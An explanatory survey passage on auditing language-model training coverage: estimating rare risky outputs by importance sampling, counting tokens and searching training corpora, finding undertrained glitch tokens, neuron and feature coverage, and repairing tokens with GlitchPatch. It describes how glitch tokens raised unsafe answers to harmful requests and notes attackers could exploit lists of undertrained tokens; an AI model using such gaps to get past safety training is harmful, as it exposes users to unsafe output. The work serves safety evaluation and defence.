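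The new method was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition and usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe might therefore reasonably prefer it.

These experiments cover single output tokens in tiny models, but other researchers have extended the idea to whole answers from larger models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies rare complete texts, on the grounds that behaviour never observed in development can occur often enough to matter once a model is widely used. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers to one fixed request. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe,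 draw answers from this altered version, then reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000.

They also found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the risk for another, and even weaker evidence about a prompt from an untested region.

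One advantage of low-probability estimation over forecasting in such regions is that the tester chooses D. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a D that gives every possible input some probability. This is easy for single tokens. If each entry in a vocabulary of 128,256 is equally likely at every position, 200,000 tokens of random text contain any particular entry about 1.6 times on average, compared with 0.02 times for the rare token in the earlier example. The tester then has samples from the region and no longer has to extrapolate.

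A D wide enough to cover combinations of tokens and kinds of prompt contains far too many inputs to test them all, so the estimators have to estimate behaviour on the rest. Importance sampling still has to find at least one input that causes the behaviour. Methods that use the model's internal activity don't need such an input, but they assume that unseen inputs produce states resembling new mixtures of the recorded ones. This assumption may fail for undertrained inputs, because training did little to determine how the network responds to them.

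Wu and Hilton use a hash function to illustrate how a better method might estimate an event's probability without sampling it. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code. But because the function is known to produce codes that behave like random numbers, the probability that a random input produces the chosen code is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Wu and others that calculates such probabilities from a network's structure without sampling, but only for networks with random weights and simple random inputs. No comparable method yet exists for a trained language model.

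## Auditing the coverage of training

Anyone with a model's training data can measure its coverage directly. Auditors with less access must infer gaps from indirect signs, such as test results.

| Access | What an audit can measure | Who can do it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | How often each token, sequence, language and kind of request occurs in each stage | The developer, or anyone if the data is public | How well the model learned from the examples |
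| Weights | Signs that a token was rare, and which internal features a text activates | Anyone, if the weights are public | Most gaps in post-training, and concepts that have no feature |
| Interface only | Failures on chosen inputs | Any user | Why the model failed, and every input nobody tried |

### Counting tokens, languages and requests

Vocabulary entries are the easiest to count, because a developer has to tokenize the training data anyway and the tokenizing program can keep a running count for each entry. The counts for a vocabulary of 248,320 entries take up about two megabytes.

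The program has to count tokens, not strings of letters. In the toy corpus, the letters "th" occur in all 900 copies of "the", but the token "th" never occurs. A text search would find 900 matches for a token that the model never saw in training.

Auditors also need to count each training stage separately. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the data for OLMo 2 32B at 4,575 billion tokens for pre-training, 34 billion for a shorter middle stage and 1.6 billion for post-training, so a combined count would reflect almost only pre-training. Suppose a language makes up 0.1% of the pre-training data and 0.01% of the post-training data. The model would learn the language from about 4.6 billion tokens, but would learn how to behave as an assistant in it from only 160,000 tokens, or perhaps 300 conversations. An auditor could then count how many of those conversations contain a refusal.

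The number of separate sources matters too, because a thousand copies of one file offer little variety. For each token in their program code, Chizhov and colleagues compared the undertrained-token score with the number of code repositories and the number of programming languages that contained the token. The number of repositories was the better guide to undertraining.

Kinds of request are harder to count, since someone must first define the categories and then sort millions of examples into them. The Good–Turing estimate can indicate how much a sample of real use leaves out. In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, the model learns from answers it generates itself, so the developer would have to save those answers as well as the prompts to have a complete record of what the model was trained on.

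### Searching trillions of tokens

A table of counts works for single tokens but soon becomes too large for sequences. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate that a table of all five-token sequences in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. Their search tool, infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there.

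Take the text "the mix the exit the mix". Sorting the passages that begin at each of its six words gives:

1. exit the mix
2. mix
3. mix the exit the mix
4. the exit the mix
5. the mix
6. the mix the exit the mix

All the passages that begin with "the mix" are next to each other, in places 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice. The program can count any phrase by finding the first and last matching places. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 40 comparisons are enough to find one place among 1.4 trillion.

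On a corpus of that size, infini-gram counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position, and one machine with 128 processor cores built it in about two days. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 vocabulary entries, and many current models have larger vocabularies, so they would need a somewhat larger index. Liu and colleagues indexed four public collections with a total of 5 trillion tokens.

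OLMoTrace applies the same kind of index to the full training data of three OLMo models, including the post-training data. It starts from an answer that one of the models has given.

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, which are those with the lowest product of token frequencies.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
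4. It merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

With data this open, outsiders could answer questions they can only guess at for closed models. If Claude Opus 5's post-training data were searchable, they could count the user messages that consist only of a dividing line or stop mid-sentence. That would directly test whether the model continued such messages because its training data included too few of them.

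Even so, a match does not show that a document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. Their index also uses Llama 2's tokenizer, not OLMo's, so its counts cannot replace a count of OLMo's own vocabulary entries.

A missing match is weak evidence of a gap, because the training data may contain the same content in different words. Even renaming the variables in program code can hide a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured how highly each tool ranked the true source of a piece of code after its variables were renamed. For pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another method, because each new name interrupts the matching passage.

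Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, search for similar words as well as exact matches. To search for "olympics gold medal", their program first lists words close in meaning to "olympics". It then extends the list one word at a time and drops every combination that does not occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. "Bronze medals" scores 0.62 out of 1 as a match for "gold medal". In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The program also found benchmark questions in training data that exact searches had missed. But it compares phrases word by word, so it could fail to match two requests for the same thing if they have few similar words.

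### Audits without the training data

When a model's weights are public but its training data is not, auditors can use the embedding indicators in place of token counts. The indicators can also reveal mistakes in data processing. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-2's tokens for tabs and carriage returns look untrained, which suggests that the training text was cleaned in a way that users' text is not.

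An auditor who can use a model only through its interface can still test the whole vocabulary if the list of entries is public. Testing 200,000 entries with three prompts each takes 600,000 requests. One person's search of DeepSeek-V3 took about 141,000, and the larger number is manageable for a company or a government institute. To test kinds of prompt, the auditor can write many versions of one request that differ only in language, format or place in the conversation, and send each version several times.

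These tests measure the behaviour that matters to users, but they cannot establish its cause. Grok answered harmful requests less safely in English than in Bengali, so an auditor who inferred training coverage from its behaviour would have concluded that training covered Bengali better than English.

### Neuron coverage and its failure as a guide

Software engineers have long measured how much of a program their tests reach, usually as the share of its lines of code that run at least once. This is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead:

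neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test input / all neurons

Neuron coverage depends on the chosen threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. Four exceed a threshold of 0 and one exceeds 0.75, so the same test has 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

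*DeepXplore* found that a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks. Looking at the remaining neurons might reveal untested behaviour.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test sets with higher neuron coverage find more faults. They took two standard methods of altering images so that a network misreads them, and added a term that makes more neurons activate. This produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks that recognise images or steer cars. Of 64 results, two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of faults found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

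The measure does slightly better on language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested several versions of it on five models, including GPT-2 and a Llama model. Coverage rose with the variety of the test inputs, as it should, in 26 of 33 set-ups for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so most of the extra coverage came from the inputs being new, not from their revealing a fault. Searches guided by coverage found only about 3% to 5% more errors.

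These results may be poor partly because a neuron usually contributes to many concepts. Common text can activate every neuron without producing the combination that represents a rare concept. A neuron also counts as covered whether or not the model's answer was right.

### Concepts missing from benchmarks and training sets

Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate concepts that share neurons, so researchers have begun to measure the coverage of autoencoder features rather than neurons. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to find what benchmarks leave untested.

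To compute a feature's coverage score on a benchmark, the audit averages the feature's strength over all the tokens in each question and adds up these averages. It then divides the total by the mean total for all features. If three features have totals of 6, 3 and 0, the mean is 3 and their coverage scores are 2, 1 and 0. The final score is the average over all the benchmarks. A concept counts as missing if its score is below about 0.007, which is less than 1% of the typical score.

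An audit using a dictionary of more than 45,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B found that 314 concepts were missing from a set of ten popular benchmarks. The missing concepts included the assistant explaining its limitations, the assistant asking for more information, and compliance with regulations. Keeping professional boundaries in role play was among the least covered concepts, while English football was among the most covered. In separate tests with Qwen3 4B, computer security was one of the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a widely used programming benchmark.

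The missing concepts concern how an assistant should behave, which post-training teaches and safety evaluators most need to test. They are missing partly because of the choice of benchmarks. The ten used cover facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, but none consists of harmful requests, so adding an ordinary safety benchmark would probably have covered more of these concepts.

Bohacek and colleagues also score how well the model does on questions that activate each concept. Llama scored poorly on questions that activated features for politely refusing a request. The score measures whether Llama answered the benchmark question correctly, so a low score does not show that it refuses badly, and a feature may simply be active on harder questions. The scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions.

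The method can list only concepts that the model has, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. It finds the ones that nobody tests, including those that the model learned in pre-training but that rarely appeared in post-training.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, apply the idea to post-training data and then fill the gaps. They start with a small training set and a large reference collection for the same task. A language model selects the features relevant to the task, and the coverage of the training set is

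coverage = relevant features active in the training set / relevant features active in the reference collection

If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the training set activates 150 of them, coverage is 75%, with 50 features missing. For each missing feature, another model writes one example that activates it strongly and one that activates it weakly. The two examples serve as a guide for writing more, and the program keeps only the new ones that activate the feature strongly enough.

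Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with performance after training. With 2,000 examples written this way, a model followed instructions about as well as one trained on 300,000 examples from an earlier method. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the coverage and performance improved. It is also the closest thing so far to an audit that finds and closes gaps in post-training. But the method counts a feature as covered after a single example, and it can't detect a gap that the training set shares with the reference collection. The tests included detecting toxic text but not refusing harmful requests in unfamiliar situations.

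Audits of this kind depend on autoencoder features, which can change when the autoencoder is retrained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder can perform well on the usual measures with much less data than it needs to learn features that reappear after retraining. Bohacek and colleagues compared dictionaries from Llama and Gemma and found that the gaps shared similar themes but not the same individual concepts, so the themes are safer to report than single features.

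### An example audit

No published audit appears to take one model through every step from counting to retesting. The nearest equivalent combines two models. OLMo v1.7 can illustrate how to find undertrained tokens because its training data is public. Qwen3.8 27B has figures for safety and repair, but only its weights are public, not its training data.

Land and Bartolo began their audit of OLMo by counting how often each vocabulary entry appeared in the first pass through the training data. They found more than 200 entries, made of spaces and line breaks, that no text can produce. More training would not help these entries, so the tokenizer needs to be corrected.

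Next, the auditor uses the embedding indicators to pick the most suspicious 2% of entries and tests those with prompts. In OLMo, testing only these entries missed 16 of the 191 tokens that fail. An auditor who has the training counts can check how often each of the 16 occurred. If one occurred a million times, its failure has some other cause and it does not belong on a list of coverage gaps.

The safety test should include four versions of each harmful request: alone, with an ordinary token added, with a flagged token added, and with that token's text split into better-trained tokens. The first two are controls that Tang and colleagues did not report when they tested Qwen with glitch tokens from a much broader list. With a thousand requests per version, the number they used, an increase from 4% to 6% would be barely distinguishable from chance.

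After the test comes the repair. GlitchPatch replaced the tokens it could with other splits of the same text, then repeated the tests.

| Qwen3.8 27B | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that fail at least one test | 29,451 | 3,681 |
| Share of the vocabulary | 11.86% | 1.48% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests with glitch tokens | 22.1% | 4.9% |

Tokens with more alternative splits were easier to repair. The success rate was 85% for tokens with one to three alternative splits and 99% for those with more than 50. For the 3,681 tokens that still fail, a developer could filter them out of users' text or include them in later training. Only further training would close the gap in coverage, since GlitchPatch just keeps the model from receiving the tokens it repairs.

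Retesting also has to cover ordinary abilities. In three models, including this one, GlitchPatch changed the average score on four general benchmarks by at most 0.025 percentage points. This is reassuring about side effects, but few questions in those benchmarks contain glitch tokens. The audit also needs repeating after any change to the weights, including fine-tuning, because the list of replacements fits only one version of the model. Rebuilding the list took 22 minutes to about two hours on eight A100 processors for the models in the study.

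The example covers only single tokens. For languages and kinds of request, nobody has published equivalent figures that link training counts to unsafe answers and then to a repair.

### What developers have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers list their main sources of data, including large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. The template does not require counts for vocabulary entries or a comparison of what each training stage covered, so readers could not use the summary to find undertrained regions.

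System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, have typically described training data by broad type, such as public web pages or licensed text. They contain many test results but have not usually explained how the tests relate to the training data.

In their 2026 paper on tokenizers, Alqahtani and colleagues argue that developers evaluating a tokenizer should routinely analyze token frequencies, inspect embeddings and remove useless entries. They also want developers to document the tokenizer's known limitations and report how many tokens each language needs for the same amount of text. Many of these checks work on existing models without retraining, so expense is a weak reason to skip them. The paper presents no new experiments and does not specify how many undertrained tokens would be too many.

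Outside audits have already led to repairs. When Land and Bartolo reported that Gemma's tokenizer split up HTML tags that had their own vocabulary entries, Google's Gemma team released a fix.

Developers who want to keep their data secret could still publish a short table showing how many vocabulary entries occurred zero times, 1 to 99 times, and 100 or more times in each training stage. This would reveal almost nothing about individual documents. A full list of undertrained tokens is more sensitive because attackers could use it, but they can already make that list themselves for models with public weights.

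### Too many combinations to count

The most serious objection to coverage audits is that models fail on combinations, which no count can cover. The 5 trillion tokens in infini-gram's index contain at least 2 quadrillion different sequences, but new text still soon includes a sequence that isn't among them. Liu and colleagues searched 360 billion tokens of similar text for the words that came before each token in unseen documents. In half the cases, the longest match was six tokens or fewer. Models usually cope with new sequences, so a count of zero for a long sequence is almost no evidence that a model will fail on it.

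Auditors can make the problem smaller by describing prompts with a few broad properties. With 20 languages, 30 subjects, 10 formats and 5 lengths, there are 30,000 combinations, but 600 well-chosen prompts can include every pair, such as every language with every subject. These prompts would catch a failure that depends on two properties, but could miss one that requires three. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly measures which combinations of safety-related concepts a set of test prompts activates inside the model.

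An incomplete audit can still be useful, because it can rank the gaps it finds by likely harm. A simple score multiplies how often people meet a gap, how often the model fails there and how bad each failure is. Suppose that in a billion uses, 1,000 contain a certain undertrained product name, the model miscopies it 90% of the time, and each mistake counts as one unit of harm. Suppose also that 10,000 uses are dangerous requests in a language with little safety training, 10% get an unsafe answer, and each unsafe answer counts as 1,000 units. The product name scores 900 and the language scores 1,000,000. The language should come first even if the auditor has overestimated the harm of an unsafe answer a hundredfold.

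The ranking is less reliable for attacks, where how often a gap comes up in normal use matters less than how easily an attacker can find it. The score also can't include gaps that nobody has listed.

It is also untested whether such rankings predict harm, and neuron coverage shows that a sensible-looking measure can fail. A developer of a fully open model could check by ranking a few hundred gaps using only training counts, then measuring the rate of unsafe outputs in each. If the highest-ranked gaps produced unsafe outputs no more often than the lowest-ranked ones, counting would be the wrong way to choose what to test.
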